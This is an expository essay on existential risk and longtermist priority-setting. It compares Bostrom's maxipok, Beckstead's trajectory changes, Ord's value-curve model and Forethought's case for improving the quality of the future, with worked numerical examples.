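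Greaves's preferred definition adds that the loss must be permanent. Without that condition, the definition would cover a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, all of whom die childless before life returns to normal in 2200. With enough victims, this would reduce expected value by as much as extinction. Greaves thinks it sensible to leave such cases out to concentrate on realistic ones. But someone who cared about expected value would have as strong a reason to stop the sadist as to prevent extinction, so the condition can only be a way of directing attention to realistic cases.

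Even what counts as extinction depends on the definition. Bostrom calls life intelligent if it can develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture, so he can treat a takeover by unconscious machines as a flawed realization instead of an extinction. Greaves's best version of an extinction-only definition refers to life that is sentient as well as intelligent, so the same takeover would normally count as extinction. Ord's "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents we create, as the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* notes.

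### From a narrow rule to "do what is best"

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) acknowledges that philosophers use "existential risk" more broadly, but proposes that it should primarily mean the risk of human extinction, because vague terms have confused public debate. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" when that is what one means.

How far maxipok departs from maximizing expected value depends on how broadly the "curtailed potential" clause is read. Suppose the future has three possible outcomes: extinction (worth 0 units), a middling civilization (50), and an excellent one (100). On a narrow reading, only extinction is a catastrophe, but on a broad reading the middling civilization is one too, because it loses half the attainable value. The table compares three projects.

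| | Extinction | Middling | Excellent | Chance of OK, narrow reading | Chance of OK, broad reading | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 20% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 65 |
| Slightly safer | 18% | 32% | 50% | 82% | 50% | 66 |
| Better quality | 20% | 20% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 70 |
| No extinction | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 75 |

On the narrow reading, maxipok ranks the slightly safer world above the one with better quality, although improving quality adds five times as much expected value. This reading assigns no value to turning middling futures into excellent ones. The broad reading corrects that ranking but wrongly ranks better quality above eliminating extinction risk entirely, because the extra futures in which humanity survives would be only middling and so would not count as OK.

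No single line gets the whole ranking right in this example, but all the lines together do. If value runs from 0 to 100, then

expected value = ∫₀¹⁰⁰ P(value > t) dt

where t is the position of the line. In words, one takes the probability of ending up above each possible line and adds these up over the whole scale. With no project, the probability is 80% for every line below 50 and 50% for every line above it, which gives 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.5 = 65. Maxipok looks at one value of t. Someone who treats every loss as a catastrophe in proportion to its size is in effect using all of them, and is maximizing expected value.

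At that point the rule is hard to criticize, but it amounts to "do what is best". It also loses its practical advantage, since a rule of thumb should be easier to apply than a full comparison of possible futures. We can ask whether a virus might kill everyone without first settling what makes a civilization excellent, but judging whether an institution would reduce the future's expected value by a tenth requires much of that comparison.

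Where the line is drawn would matter much less if middling futures were very unlikely. Bostrom relied on this in a 2013 reply to Beckstead, quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, when he wrote that the concept is most useful if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If there were no middling futures, the narrow and broad readings would give the same probabilities, and both would rank projects by expected value.

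## Beckstead's 2013 account of trajectory changes

Bostrom made his remark about very good and very bad futures in reply to a post that Beckstead published online in May 2013. That month Beckstead also completed a longer version of the argument, his doctoral dissertation in philosophy at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead 2013). He argued that what matters most, in expectation, is the general path our descendants take over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney refer readers to the dissertation for the thesis of strong longtermism.

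### Proximate benefits, faster development and changes of path

Beckstead calls this path the world's development trajectory, a rough summary of how the future will unfold. He suggests picturing it as a set of graphs showing, over time, how rich and happy people are, what technology they have, how far science and culture have developed, and how well things are going overall. If history is not deterministic, many trajectories are possible, and "the" trajectory is shorthand for a probability distribution over them.

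Beckstead distinguishes three ways an action can do good. Curing a child's blindness has proximate benefits, such as a better life for the child, which are short-run, fairly predictable and what people usually have in mind. It may also speed up development. The child may grow up to be more productive, so that the economy grows slightly faster and some inventions arrive earlier. The world then moves along the same trajectory more quickly. The third way is a trajectory change, which alters the path itself. Beckstead's extreme example is preventing an existential catastrophe, and his example of a much smaller change is the loss of a species of dolphin that people loved.

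Distinguishing a trajectory change from faster development requires asking what would have happened otherwise. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so he affected when people got electric light but not whether they got it. Beckstead thinks the same is probably true of the printing press, the wheelbarrow and the computer. The US Constitution is different, because a particular group of men wrote it and could easily have written something else. It still shapes government policy, and it is hard to amend, so the original choice tends to last. Beckstead also counts the death of Jesus and Paul's writing of his epistles as trajectory changes, because Christian morality still influences the world and a dominant religion with exactly those moral teachings was not bound to arise.

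Social scientists call something path dependent when it could easily have turned out differently but past events have made it hard or impossible to change. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. Its layout suited early typewriters, many people learned it, and using the same layout as everyone else has advantages, so it would survive even if another were better. Beckstead is interested in effects that last far longer.

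Most effects do not last that long. Beckstead grants that if we can fix some future problem now, the people who face it will usually be able to fix it too. He gives two reasons why they might not. Their values may have changed, so that they no longer see a problem, or a bad standard may have become so entrenched that replacing it costs more than it is worth. When readers of the post pressed him for cases, he suggested three:

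- Early in a spacefaring civilization, people divide up the available resources according to wealth. Those who would use them best happen to be poorer, so a smaller share ever goes to good uses.
- A constitution unfairly favors some classes of people, and amending it takes a large supermajority that never forms.
- Engineers settle on a type of hardware or software that is slightly worse than an alternative, and switching never becomes worthwhile.

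Beckstead thought a poor technical standard could reduce the future's value by only an extremely small fraction, though there might be many such standards. None of the three cases has to count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity could keep most of its potential in each.

### The gap in the fifth step

Beckstead's post reconstructs Bostrom's argument in six steps, which in slightly simplified form are:

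1. Humanity's future influence is astronomically large in expectation.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically large.
3. If the expected value is that large, maximizing humanity's long-term potential matters most.
4. Some of our actions can be expected to reduce existential risk by an amount that is not ridiculously small.
5. If maximizing potential matters most and some actions reduce existential risk by such an amount, then the best action depends mainly on the effects on existential risk.
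6. Therefore the best action depends mainly on the effects on existential risk.

In the dissertation, making the future even one millionth better in expectation counts as "not ridiculously small."

Beckstead objected to the fifth step. Even if potential matters most and we can reduce existential risk, other ways to increase potential may work better. He found Bostrom's arguments against speed and proximate benefits plausible, but he knew of no comparable argument against other lasting improvements, such as passing better moral values on to the next generation.

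Beckstead agrees that preventing extinction would be better than improving social norms in a way that makes the future one millionth better, but he regards the size of a problem as only weak evidence about whether to work on it. The decision also depends on how much effort others are already making, how easy progress is, and how much more money or labor the work could use. Suppose one project has a one in ten million chance of preventing an otherwise certain extinction, and another has a one in five chance of making the whole future a millionth better. The first is worth a ten-millionth of the future's value and the second is worth twice as much, even though extinction is a million times larger as a problem.

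He therefore replaces the last three steps:

- 4′. Some of our actions can be expected to change the world's trajectory by an amount that is not ridiculously small.
- 5′. If maximizing potential matters most and some actions change the trajectory by such an amount, then the best action depends mainly on the effects on the trajectory.
- 6′. Therefore the best action depends mainly on the effects on the trajectory.

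Preventing an existential catastrophe is itself a trajectory change, so anyone who accepts Bostrom's conclusion must also accept Beckstead's, though the reverse doesn't hold. Beckstead calls the new argument strictly more plausible, though less focused. Altruists who accept Bostrom's conclusion know to look for projects that reduce existential risk, while those who accept only Beckstead's still have to compare such projects with every other kind of lasting improvement.

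### What a one-in-a-million change is worth

Beckstead quantifies the comparison in his dissertation. He values a long future by dividing it into periods of, say, a century. He assumes that a century in which people live good lives is better than one in which nothing of value happens, and that a century's value does not depend on when it occurs or, mostly, on what happens in other centuries. He also assumes that an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value. Total utilitarians accept all these assumptions, and so can some people who reject their way of adding up welfare within a century.

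Beckstead thinks it reasonable to give humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of surviving for 100 trillion. The expected length of the future is then at least

1% × 1% × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years

If future centuries are on average at least as good as the present one, a future of 10 billion years is worth at least 100 million times as much as the last hundred years. Reducing existential risk by one in a million then adds 10,000 expected years, which is worth a hundred centuries. Beckstead compares this with a dramatic worldwide success that makes the present century go twice as well, which is worth one additional century.

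The same arithmetic applies to a lasting improvement in quality. If every period of a 10-billion-year future becomes one millionth better, the gain again equals the value of 10,000 years.

| Achievement | Equivalent in years as good as the present |
|---|---|
| Speeding up development as much as is realistic | Decades at most |
| Making this century go twice as well | 100 |
| Reducing existential risk by one in a million | 10,000 |
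| Making the whole future one millionth better | 10,000 |

The bottom two rows match exactly only if the risk is small to begin with. If there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, the expected 10 billion years already account for it, and the future would last 12.5 billion years in expectation if we were sure to avoid catastrophe. Reducing the risk by one in a million then adds 12,500 years, compared with 10,000 for the improvement in quality. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in everything else.

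Nearly all of the 10 billion expected years come from the one in ten thousand chance that humanity lasts 100 trillion years. Without that possibility, a 1% chance of a billion years gives an expected future of only 10 million years. Reducing risk by one in a million would then be worth 10 years, which is less than making this century go twice as well. Beckstead's case for putting the far future first therefore relies on a small chance of an extremely long future. His case for treating quality and survival alike doesn't depend on that chance, because a shorter expected future reduces the value of improving either by the same factor.

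Beckstead wrote that persistent changes in values and social norms could make the future a hundredth, a thousandth or a millionth better or worse. On his figures, an improvement of a hundredth would be worth 100 million years, the same as reducing existential risk by a percentage point. But he didn't estimate how likely any particular project was to achieve such an improvement. For existential risk, he could at least point to work that had probably reduced it, such as tracking large asteroids and monitoring disease outbreaks. He later told readers of the post that he had no quantitative arguments about smaller trajectory changes and saw no clear way to develop them. He added that he knew of no uncontroversial estimate, even to within a factor of a hundred, of the cost-effectiveness of any organization working on existential risk. So on his figures a small improvement in the future's quality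 would be worth as much as a small reduction in risk, but he didn't establish which would be easier to achieve.

### Broad and targeted strategies

Beckstead places ways of shaping the far future on a spectrum from targeted to broad. Deflecting an asteroid is highly targeted, because it aims at one specific effect. Promoting economic growth, helping the poor and educating talented young people are broad, because their long-run benefits would come mostly through effects that nobody can foresee. Persuading powerful people that the future matters falls in between. At the broad extreme, someone would pursue near-term benefits or faster development and trust that later generations will benefit too.

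Beckstead thought taking smaller trajectory changes into account gave people a reason to favor broader strategies. One can list the largest existential risks and ask how to reduce each, but there are too many possible smaller changes to list, and their importance is often impossible to see in advance. Nobody could have predicted the long-run influence of Jesus's life. When the US Constitution was being written, people could tell it might have lasting consequences, but it would have been hard to say which clauses to push for. Beckstead's general principle is that the worse we are at predicting something, the less our plans should depend on specific predictions about it. He suggested improving education, parenting, science and politics, and spreading humanitarian values, hoping this would produce many small, unpredictable improvements.

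However, an unpredictable change may be for the worse. Beckstead conceded that broad strategies depend on speculative assumptions about how ordinary good works affect the long run, and that the size of the effects is extremely hard to estimate. Targeted strategies often depend on speculation too, in the form of plans with many steps, and it is hard to tell whether one is making progress. He concluded only that people trying to shape the far future should take broad approaches more seriously than they did.

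One of his calculations shows how sensitive the matter is. Suppose that over the next hundred years there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war kills everyone. Suppose also that faster development takes the world through this period in 99 years instead of 100, and so lowers the chance of the first war by a hundredth of its value. The reduction in existential risk is

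1% × 1% × 1% × 1% = 10⁻⁸

and a hundred-millionth of 10 billion years is 100 years. A single year's progress would then be worth a hundred times as much for its effect on risk as for the year itself. Beckstead was open to the possibility that someone else's calculation would show a loss of 100 years instead. He thought it unlikely that the effects would cancel out, but he did not claim to know which way they went.

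This uncertainty weakens some of the practical conclusions he drew. In the dissertation he came to regard reducing suffering on factory farms as much less important relative to other causes, because he believed it did very little to shape the far future. It also seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. But innovation and productivity mostly speed up development, which by his own account has only minor benefits unless it also changes the trajectory. If we don't know whether faster development makes the long-run future better or worse, we cannot say that a life that contributes more to development is more important to save.

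Some later writers tried to avoid predicting what would be good for the future. *Thoughts on “trajectory changes”*, a forum post from 2021, argues that we cannot reliably make good trajectory changes now, and should instead help later generations create the futures they want. It recommends research into global priorities, better forecasting, better government and a greater general capacity to solve problems. On this view, if our descendants have a right to choose their own future, we may wrong them by making irreversible choices on their behalf. This is still a broad strategy, and it still assumes that later generations will use their greater knowledge and power well.

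How broad a strategy should be is a separate question from whether it should aim at humanity's survival or the quality of its future. Forethought recognizes this in *Mitigating Catastrophic Risk*, a list of possible research projects, which includes the question of whether promoting good institutions or global peace would reduce existential risk more effectively than working on one danger, such as engineered pandemics. Someone could accept maxipok and spend everything on schools, or reject it and campaign for a single clause in a treaty on the ownership of space.

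### Bostrom's reply

Beckstead e-mailed the post to Bostrom before publishing it and included Bostrom's reply at the end. Bostrom began by warning that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it amounts to "do what is best" or "maximize expected good". He wrote that a philosopher who stopped there would have achieved "perfect sterility". To reach a useful principle, he argued, we have to look at the world as well as our concepts.

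His second point was that existential risk already covers many trajectory changes, such as becoming permanently locked into a radically suboptimal state. He granted that if many roughly equally plausible futures differed in quality by degrees, one would need "a more complicated calculation". But he gave two reasons to expect a sharper division between futures. One was that extinction either happens or does not. The other was the idea that many sufficiently good civilizations would over time "asymptote to the optimal track", or come ever closer to the best possible path. If so, small differences in their starting points would hardly matter.

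Bostrom then qualified this picture, writing that a more careful analysis has good reasons to consider effects that the simple concept of existential risk leaves out. He thought it obviously important to reduce the chance of futures worse than nothing. In some scenarios, global values and the degree of coordination might also vary more or less continuously, and the value of the long-term outcome might vary with them. How much this matters depends partly on unsettled questions about what is valuable, so we also need to decide how to act when we are unsure of our values. He suggested that people with different views might agree to aim for a civilization we could trust to settle such questions well where they have answers, and to find mutually beneficial compromises where they do not.

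Bostrom ended by saying that maxipok does not require direct and concrete methods such as asteroid defense. Whether direct or indirect work reduces existential risk more, he said, is "an altogether separate question". Beckstead accepted this and updated the post to note that Bostrom regards maxipok as neutral between broad and targeted methods.

The charge that Beckstead's principle is sterile is only partly fair. The principle still excludes a good deal, because it implies that proximate benefits and faster development are unimportant in themselves compared with trajectory changes. That is a substantial claim, and most people who give to charity do not act on it. But maxipok is easier to apply. A donor who follows Beckstead in choosing between an asteroid survey and a school must also estimate how the school might affect values and institutions over billions of years, which nobody knows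 how to do.

However, a rule that is easier to apply is no better if it leaves out something important, and Bostrom concedes in his remarks about values and coordination that this one might. In his response, printed with the reply, Beckstead said that much depends on whether advanced civilizations could settle into a wide range of stable conditions or whether those that survive long enough naturally converge on something close to the best. The concept of existential risk is more useful the more confident we are of convergence, and other trajectory changes deserve more attention if we are less confident. He added that unless we can be highly confident of convergence, the size of the future alone cannot make us confident that reducing existential risk is more important than creating other positive trajectory changes. We would also need evidence about how neglected and tractable each kind of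 work is.

Bostrom offered convergence as "a thought", without evidence, and Beckstead did not try to refute it. He did not need to, because he claimed only that Bostrom's argument had a gap, and an unproved possibility of convergence does not fill it. This limited claim also did not require him to show that working on smaller trajectory changes is better than working on existential risk, and he neither showed nor said that it was.

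### Better lives instead of more lives

Beckstead (2014) offered a different reason to care about the quality of the future in *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*. Critics often complained that the astronomical waste argument relied on a disputed view about creating people. Beckstead tried to do without that view by asking only how good future people's lives will be if there are any such people.

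Beckstead started from a case of Parfit's. A community can conserve its resources or use them up. If it uses them up, people will be slightly better off for two centuries, then much worse off for many centuries. The choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually entirely different people will exist under each policy. Provided their lives are still worth living, the people born into the poorer world cannot complain that the policy harmed them, because without it they would never have existed. Yet nearly everyone thinks the community has a reason to conserve. Even defenders of person-affecting views usually feel they owe an explanation of this judgment.

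Beckstead combined this judgment with his Principle of Scale. Under this principle, other things being equal, it is N times better to ensure a higher quality of life for N people than for one, even if who those people are depends on what we do. If conservation matters for a few thousand people, it matters far more for the astronomical number who may live in the far future. Lasting changes in quality of life would then outweigh short-term concerns, even for someone who sees no value in adding happy people to the world.

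Both parts of the argument are open to challenge. Someone who strictly holds a person-affecting view can insist that using up the resources is not bad for anyone. Beckstead also admits that some philosophers would reject the Principle of Scale because they think helping one more person matters less when many others already exist. A commenter on the post added that we may accept the principle in ordinary cases for reasons that don't apply to astronomical numbers, in which case its success there is weak evidence for extending it.

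But the argument appeals to a wider range of people than the case for preventing extinction. People who care only about average welfare see no gain in a longer future of the same quality, but they can accept this argument because, with the population fixed, raising N people's welfare increases the average N times as much as raising one person's by the same amount. Another commenter noted that the argument also appeals to people who care mainly about reducing suffering. For both groups, smaller trajectory changes might matter more than survival, a stronger conclusion than Beckstead drew in 2013.

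### How the term narrowed

Later writers often use "trajectory change" in a narrower sense than Beckstead did. A list of research questions in Forethought's *Longtermism* (2025) describes trajectory changes as "smaller but very persistent/long-lasting improvements to total value achieved at every time" and presents them as an alternative to reducing existential risk. The 2021 forum post interprets the same definition as conditional on avoiding an existential catastrophe, so that a trajectory change raises the chance of a good future rather than a merely okay one. MacAskill and Assadi make a similar distinction in *Beyond Existential Risk*, where they split an action's gain into two parts and call the part that comes from better quality its "trajectory impact".

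These narrower senses do not quite agree with each other either. Trajectory impact can be large. If only the loss of 90% of the attainable value counts as a catastrophe, then turning a future worth 50 units into one worth 100 is pure trajectory impact, even though it doubles the value of everything to come. It is "smaller" only in that it does not involve causing or preventing an existential catastrophe.

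The EA Forum's wiki entry *Trajectory change* includes both usages. It defines the term as a persistent change to total value "at every point in the long-term future", then quotes Beckstead's broader account and counts reducing existential risk as one kind of trajectory change. In the comments, one reader objected that reducing existential risk does not seem to fit the definition. Another, William Kiely, had expected the term to cover any change in the next few decades that helps civilization through a dangerous period. He imagined a change that lowers welfare for a few decades but prepares people better for existential risks. This would improve the long-term future in expectation but would not raise value at every point, because the early years would be worse. As he recalled, MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* would exclude it too.

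The narrower sense of "trajectory change" is convenient for comparing quality with survival, because Beckstead's sense covers both. But it changes the meaning of his conclusion that people should focus on trajectory changes. He counted preventing extinction as one, and in his dissertation he called reducing existential risk potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future. In the narrower sense, the same conclusion would exclude preventing extinction.

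## Comparing survival and quality on one scale

Beckstead pictured the world's trajectory as a set of graphs. They help distinguish a change of path from faster progress, but they don't help calculate what either is worth. Ord (2023), in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, uses a single graph. The horizontal axis is time, and the height of the curve is humanity's value at each moment, in units per year. The area under the curve, from now until humanity's end, is the total value of the future. The value of an action that changes the curve is the area under the new curve minus the area under the old one.

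For a classical utilitarian, the height is the happiness minus the suffering at that time. People with other values can include equality, art or knowledge. Ord's method requires only that value can be added up, at least roughly, and that each part of it belongs to a particular time. This rules out judging the future by the average welfare of everyone who will ever live, but it allows averaging welfare at each moment and then adding up the moments. Ord gives value the same weight whenever it occurs.

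If the future lasts T years and averages A units of value a year, its total value is A × T. Writing v₀ for the value per year now, the coming century is worth about 100 × v₀, so

value of the future ÷ value of this century ≈ (A ÷ v₀) × (T ÷ 100)

Ord thinks the height and length of the future could each be a factor of a billion or more. Length alone would be enough to make the case for longtermism, but he keeps the two separate because the value of some actions grows with only one of them.

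### Four ways to change the curve

To evaluate an arbitrary change, we would need to know the whole shape of the curve, which nobody does. Ord therefore studies four simple changes whose value depends on only a few of its features:

- An advancement shifts the curve to the left, so that humanity reaches every later point some years sooner.
- A speed-up compresses the curve horizontally. With a speed-up of 1%, humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.
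- A gain raises the curve by the same amount at every time.
- An enhancement multiplies its height by the same factor at every time.

The value of the first two depends on whether they also bring humanity's end forward. If the sun will burn out on a fixed date, an advancement of one year removes a year at today's level and adds one at the final level. But if humanity is going to destroy itself with some invention, it will also reach that invention a year sooner, so it loses a year at today's level without gaining one at the final level.

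In the table, v₁ is the value per year at the end, and the last row is a reduction in near-term existential risk. The example assumes a future of a million years in which value rises steadily from 1 unit a year to 19, for an average of 10 and a total of 10 million. The advancement is one year, the gain is 0.1 units a year, and the other changes are 1%.

| Change | Value added | Example, in units |
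|---|---|---|
| Advancement by d years, end date fixed | (v₁ − v₀) × d | 18 |
| Advancement by d years, end comes sooner | −v₀ × d | −1 |
| Speed-up by a factor s, end date fixed | (v₁ − A) × (1 − 1/s) × T | about 89,000 |
| Speed-up by a factor s, end comes sooner | −A × (1 − 1/s) × T | about −99,000 |
| Gain of g units a year | g × T | 100,000 |
| Enhancement by a factor e | (e − 1) × A × T | 100,000 |
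| Chance of survival multiplied by p | (p − 1) × A × T | 100,000 |

For the last row, Ord treats near-term risk as a single risk at the start and counts the future as worth nothing if humanity does not survive it. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% therefore multiplies the future's expected value by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%. The 20% risk also lowers the expected value of every other change by a fifth, but Ord leaves this out because it does not affect the comparison.

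### Which changes can rival risk reduction

The same formula gives the value of enhancements and of risk reduction, so the better choice is whichever has the larger percentage. Both values grow with the length and height of the future.

The value of a gain grows only with the length of humanity's future. In the example, a gain of 0.1 units a year is as good as a 1% enhancement because the average year is worth 10 units. If the average were 1,000, the same gain would match an enhancement of only 0.01%. Ord suggests that saving a species or a work of art might be a gain, if its value depends only on how long it lasts. In comments on the chapter, MacAskill suggests preserving places such as Olympus Mons, the giant volcano on Mars, as another example. He points out that part of the value of saving pandas comes from future people who would like to see one. That part grows with the population,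 so it is probably an enhancement.

The value of a pure advancement does not grow with the length of the future. In the example, a year's advancement is worth 18 units, and raising the chance of survival by one part in a million is worth 10. If the future lasted a billion years with the same starting and final levels, the advancement would still be worth 18 units, but the increase in the chance of survival would be worth 10,000. Ord thinks that advancing all progress by a year might take about a year's work by everyone alive, and that raising the chance of survival by one part in a million is much more achievable. This supports Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed.

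Advancements would be worth more if value grew exponentially until humanity's end. With growth of 2% a year, being one year ahead would make every later year 2% better, so the advancement would also be an enhancement. Ord doubts that such growth could last, since a civilization spreading through space would gain resources roughly in proportion to the cube of the time elapsed. MacAskill also considers endless exponential growth very unlikely, but such a future would be worth so much that even a tiny chance of it might dominate the calculation. He writes that he hates this argument because it makes what we should do depend on extremely small probabilities.

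MacAskill also notes that some delays could be much longer than a year. A collapse to pre-industrial technology might set humanity back by thousands of years. Delay also reduces the resources we can reach, which Ord's simple model leaves out. The expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of it out of reach each year. MacAskill calculates that if alien civilizations are also spreading, and we would meet them in about a billion years, we lose about a millionth of the resources we could have reached with each year of delay. A thousand-year delay would then reduce the future's value by 0.1%. He considers this much less than the expected loss from human-made existential risks, but more than the loss from natural ones.

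The formula for the value of a speed-up is promising, but real speed-ups are hard to find. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so Ord thinks the first farmers probably only brought forward a change that would have happened anyway. He leaves open whether rarer inventions, such as the phonetic alphabet, permanently sped up progress. MacAskill does not see how any action could speed up the whole of a long future. If progress eventually levels off, an apparent speed-up will only have brought humanity to the plateau sooner. The formula gives the same result, because on a long plateau the average value is close to the final value, so the difference between them is close to zero.

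Enhancements also have to be improvements that would not have happened otherwise. Suppose an improvement makes every year 1% better, but someone else would have made it 1,000 years later. In the example, where each of those years is worth about one unit, only the first 1,000 years benefit, so the improvement is worth about 10 units instead of 100,000. Ord considers this a serious problem for many proposed enhancements. Preventing an existential catastrophe meets the requirement more easily, because such a catastrophe is by definition irreversible, or nearly so.

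MacAskill agrees that we should begin with more doubt about whether enhancements last, but thinks Ord gives them "short shrift". He argues that future people may not want an improvement, and so may never make it. He imagines two societies, one that tries to maximize pleasure and one that tries to satisfy preferences. Even if the first produces more value, members of the second have no reason to switch if they do not care about the difference. Expecting them to switch anyway means assuming that they will discover the moral truth and act on it. Ord's best candidate for an enhancement, improving humanity's values before they become locked in, does not need that assumption.

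### Splitting an action's effect in two

A policy can change both survival and quality. If it raises each by 1%, the future's expected value rises by 2.01%, since 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201. The extra 0.01% comes from the two changes together. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses a formula that splits an action's gain between survival and quality, and counts this extra 0.01% as part of the gain from quality.

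Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do, with the value after a catastrophe set at zero. The letter x marks the action, and b marks a baseline in which one wastes the time or money instead. The action changes expected value by

PxKx − PbKb = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The right-hand side comes from subtracting PxKb and adding it back. MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact.

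In one example, a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but lowers the value of the future by 5% if humanity survives. If survival without the world government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, for a total of −0.04.

The formula multiplies the extra chance of survival by the old quality. One could equally use the new quality, which gives (Px − Pb)Kx + Pb(Kx − Kb).

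| How to value the extra survival | Effect through survival | Effect through quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the old quality | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 1 × −0.05 = −0.05 | −0.04 |
| At the new quality | 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 | 0.99 × −0.05 = −0.0495 | −0.04 |

The two splits differ by 0.0005, which is the joint effect of a 1-point rise in survival and a 5% fall in quality. This effect can be much larger. If a project raises the chance of survival from 50% to 100% and the value of surviving from 10 units to 20, expected value rises from 5 to 20. The first split attributes 5 of the 15 extra units to survival and 10 to quality, while the second attributes 10 to survival and 5 to quality. The share of a project's value that comes from reducing risk is therefore partly a matter of convention, but we can choose between projects using only the total, which is the same under both splits.

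Whether the world government is worth creating depends on the extinction risk without it and on how long the loss of quality lasts. If the risk were 10% instead of 1%, creating the government would raise expected value by 0.05. The break-even point is a risk of 5%. If authoritarian control affected only the first tenth of the future's value, the loss would be 0.005, and the government would be worth having even at the original 1% risk. The case shows that lowering existential risk can make the future worse in expectation, but not that this is common.

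MacAskill and Assadi use the split to restate maxipok more precisely. Their version is the demanding claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best on existential impact alone. "Near-best" might mean achieving 90% of the maximum possible impact, and "close to near-best" might mean 88%.

In the comments on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, a reader who had once broadly accepted maxipok was unsure they had ever believed anything so strong. Before giving up the rule, the reader wanted practical guidance on finding better projects, not only proof that some exist. The reader also objected that MacAskill and Assadi do not directly argue that looking for such projects would do more good in expectation than following maxipok.

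### The room for improvement

In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the opening essay of Forethought's series, MacAskill had already argued that improving quality could compete with reducing risk. He starts with how far each factor is from its maximum. On his figures of 80% for survival and 10% for quality, removing all the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

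In general, with S for the chance of survival and F for the value of a surviving future, the ratio is

[S × (1 − F)] ÷ [(1 − S) × F]

It is greater than one whenever F is lower than S, and it grows quickly as the two move apart.

| S | F | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from reaching the best feasible quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
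| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

In *The basic case for better futures*, the technical appendix to the series, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) judge that the first and the last two rows span a reasonable range of estimates. Their best guess is a ratio of around 100.

These ratios depend heavily on the standard of comparison. The best feasible future is so good that one worth a tenth as much might still be wonderful. MacAskill thinks the step from today's world to an ordinary idea of utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best feasible future. If we came to believe that the best future was ten times better than we had thought, but expected the same future as before, F would fall to a tenth of its earlier value and the ratio would rise more than tenfold, even though what we could achieve would not have changed.

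The appendix gives a second reason to think that the usual case for survival is overstated. The worlds that need saving may be worse than average. Forethought imagines that we are equally likely to live in a well-run world, where F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%, or a badly run one, where F is 1% and the risk is 38%. If we prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that our world is the badly run one is

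0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02) = 95%

The future we save is then worth 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9% of the best feasible value. The average across the two worlds is 10%, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what it first seemed.

This discount depends on why the world was in danger. A war caused by bad government is evidence about the society that would have survived it, but an asteroid is not, since it is as likely to threaten a well-run world as a badly run one. Some evidence of danger could also raise the value of survival. If AI systems need much less computing power than expected, a hostile takeover becomes more likely, but a good future could also produce more value with the same resources. Forethought considers the first effect stronger, but acknowledges that this is debatable.

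Human extinction might also destroy less value than it appears to, because another civilization could take our place. Forethought thinks that if humans died out but other species survived, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilization eventually. It also thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. If these successors used resources as well as we would, saving humanity would add less value to the universe than the formula implies.

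### Whether the gap can be closed

A large gap in quality gives altruists reason to work on it only if they can narrow it. MacAskill calls low tractability the strongest argument against his view, and says it is why he rates work on quality as only comparable to work on survival.

Work on survival has more potential allies. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, a participant named OscarD argued that a broader coalition will support preventing extinction than other long-term changes, which makes preventing extinction more tractable but work on values more neglected. MacAskill agreed with this framing. Forethought illustrates the point by noting that the US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. At that price, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of a catastrophe that kills every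 American is worth more than $1 trillion to Americans alone. People will not actually spend that much, but the figure indicates how much support there could be once they take the danger seriously. Few people have a comparable interest in how distant galaxies are used.

Improving quality also requires agreement between governments more often than ensuring survival does. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but it cannot settle who owns other solar systems. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. Some of these decisions may come only after powerful AI has transformed the world. Work done now might then be irrelevant, or the new field might take too long to produce anything useful.

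Forethought replies that tractability usually varies less than the size or neglectedness of a problem. Suppose each doubling of resources solves another 10% of a typical problem. For a problem one-tenth as tractable, each doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the original resources. For a problem ten times as tractable, a single doubling would solve nearly all of it. Large, neglected problems that are this easy must be rare, so the tractability of most problems that seem tractable at all should vary by no more than a factor of about a hundred. This argument gives some reason to investigate a new area, but it does not apply to problems that nobody knows how to approach.

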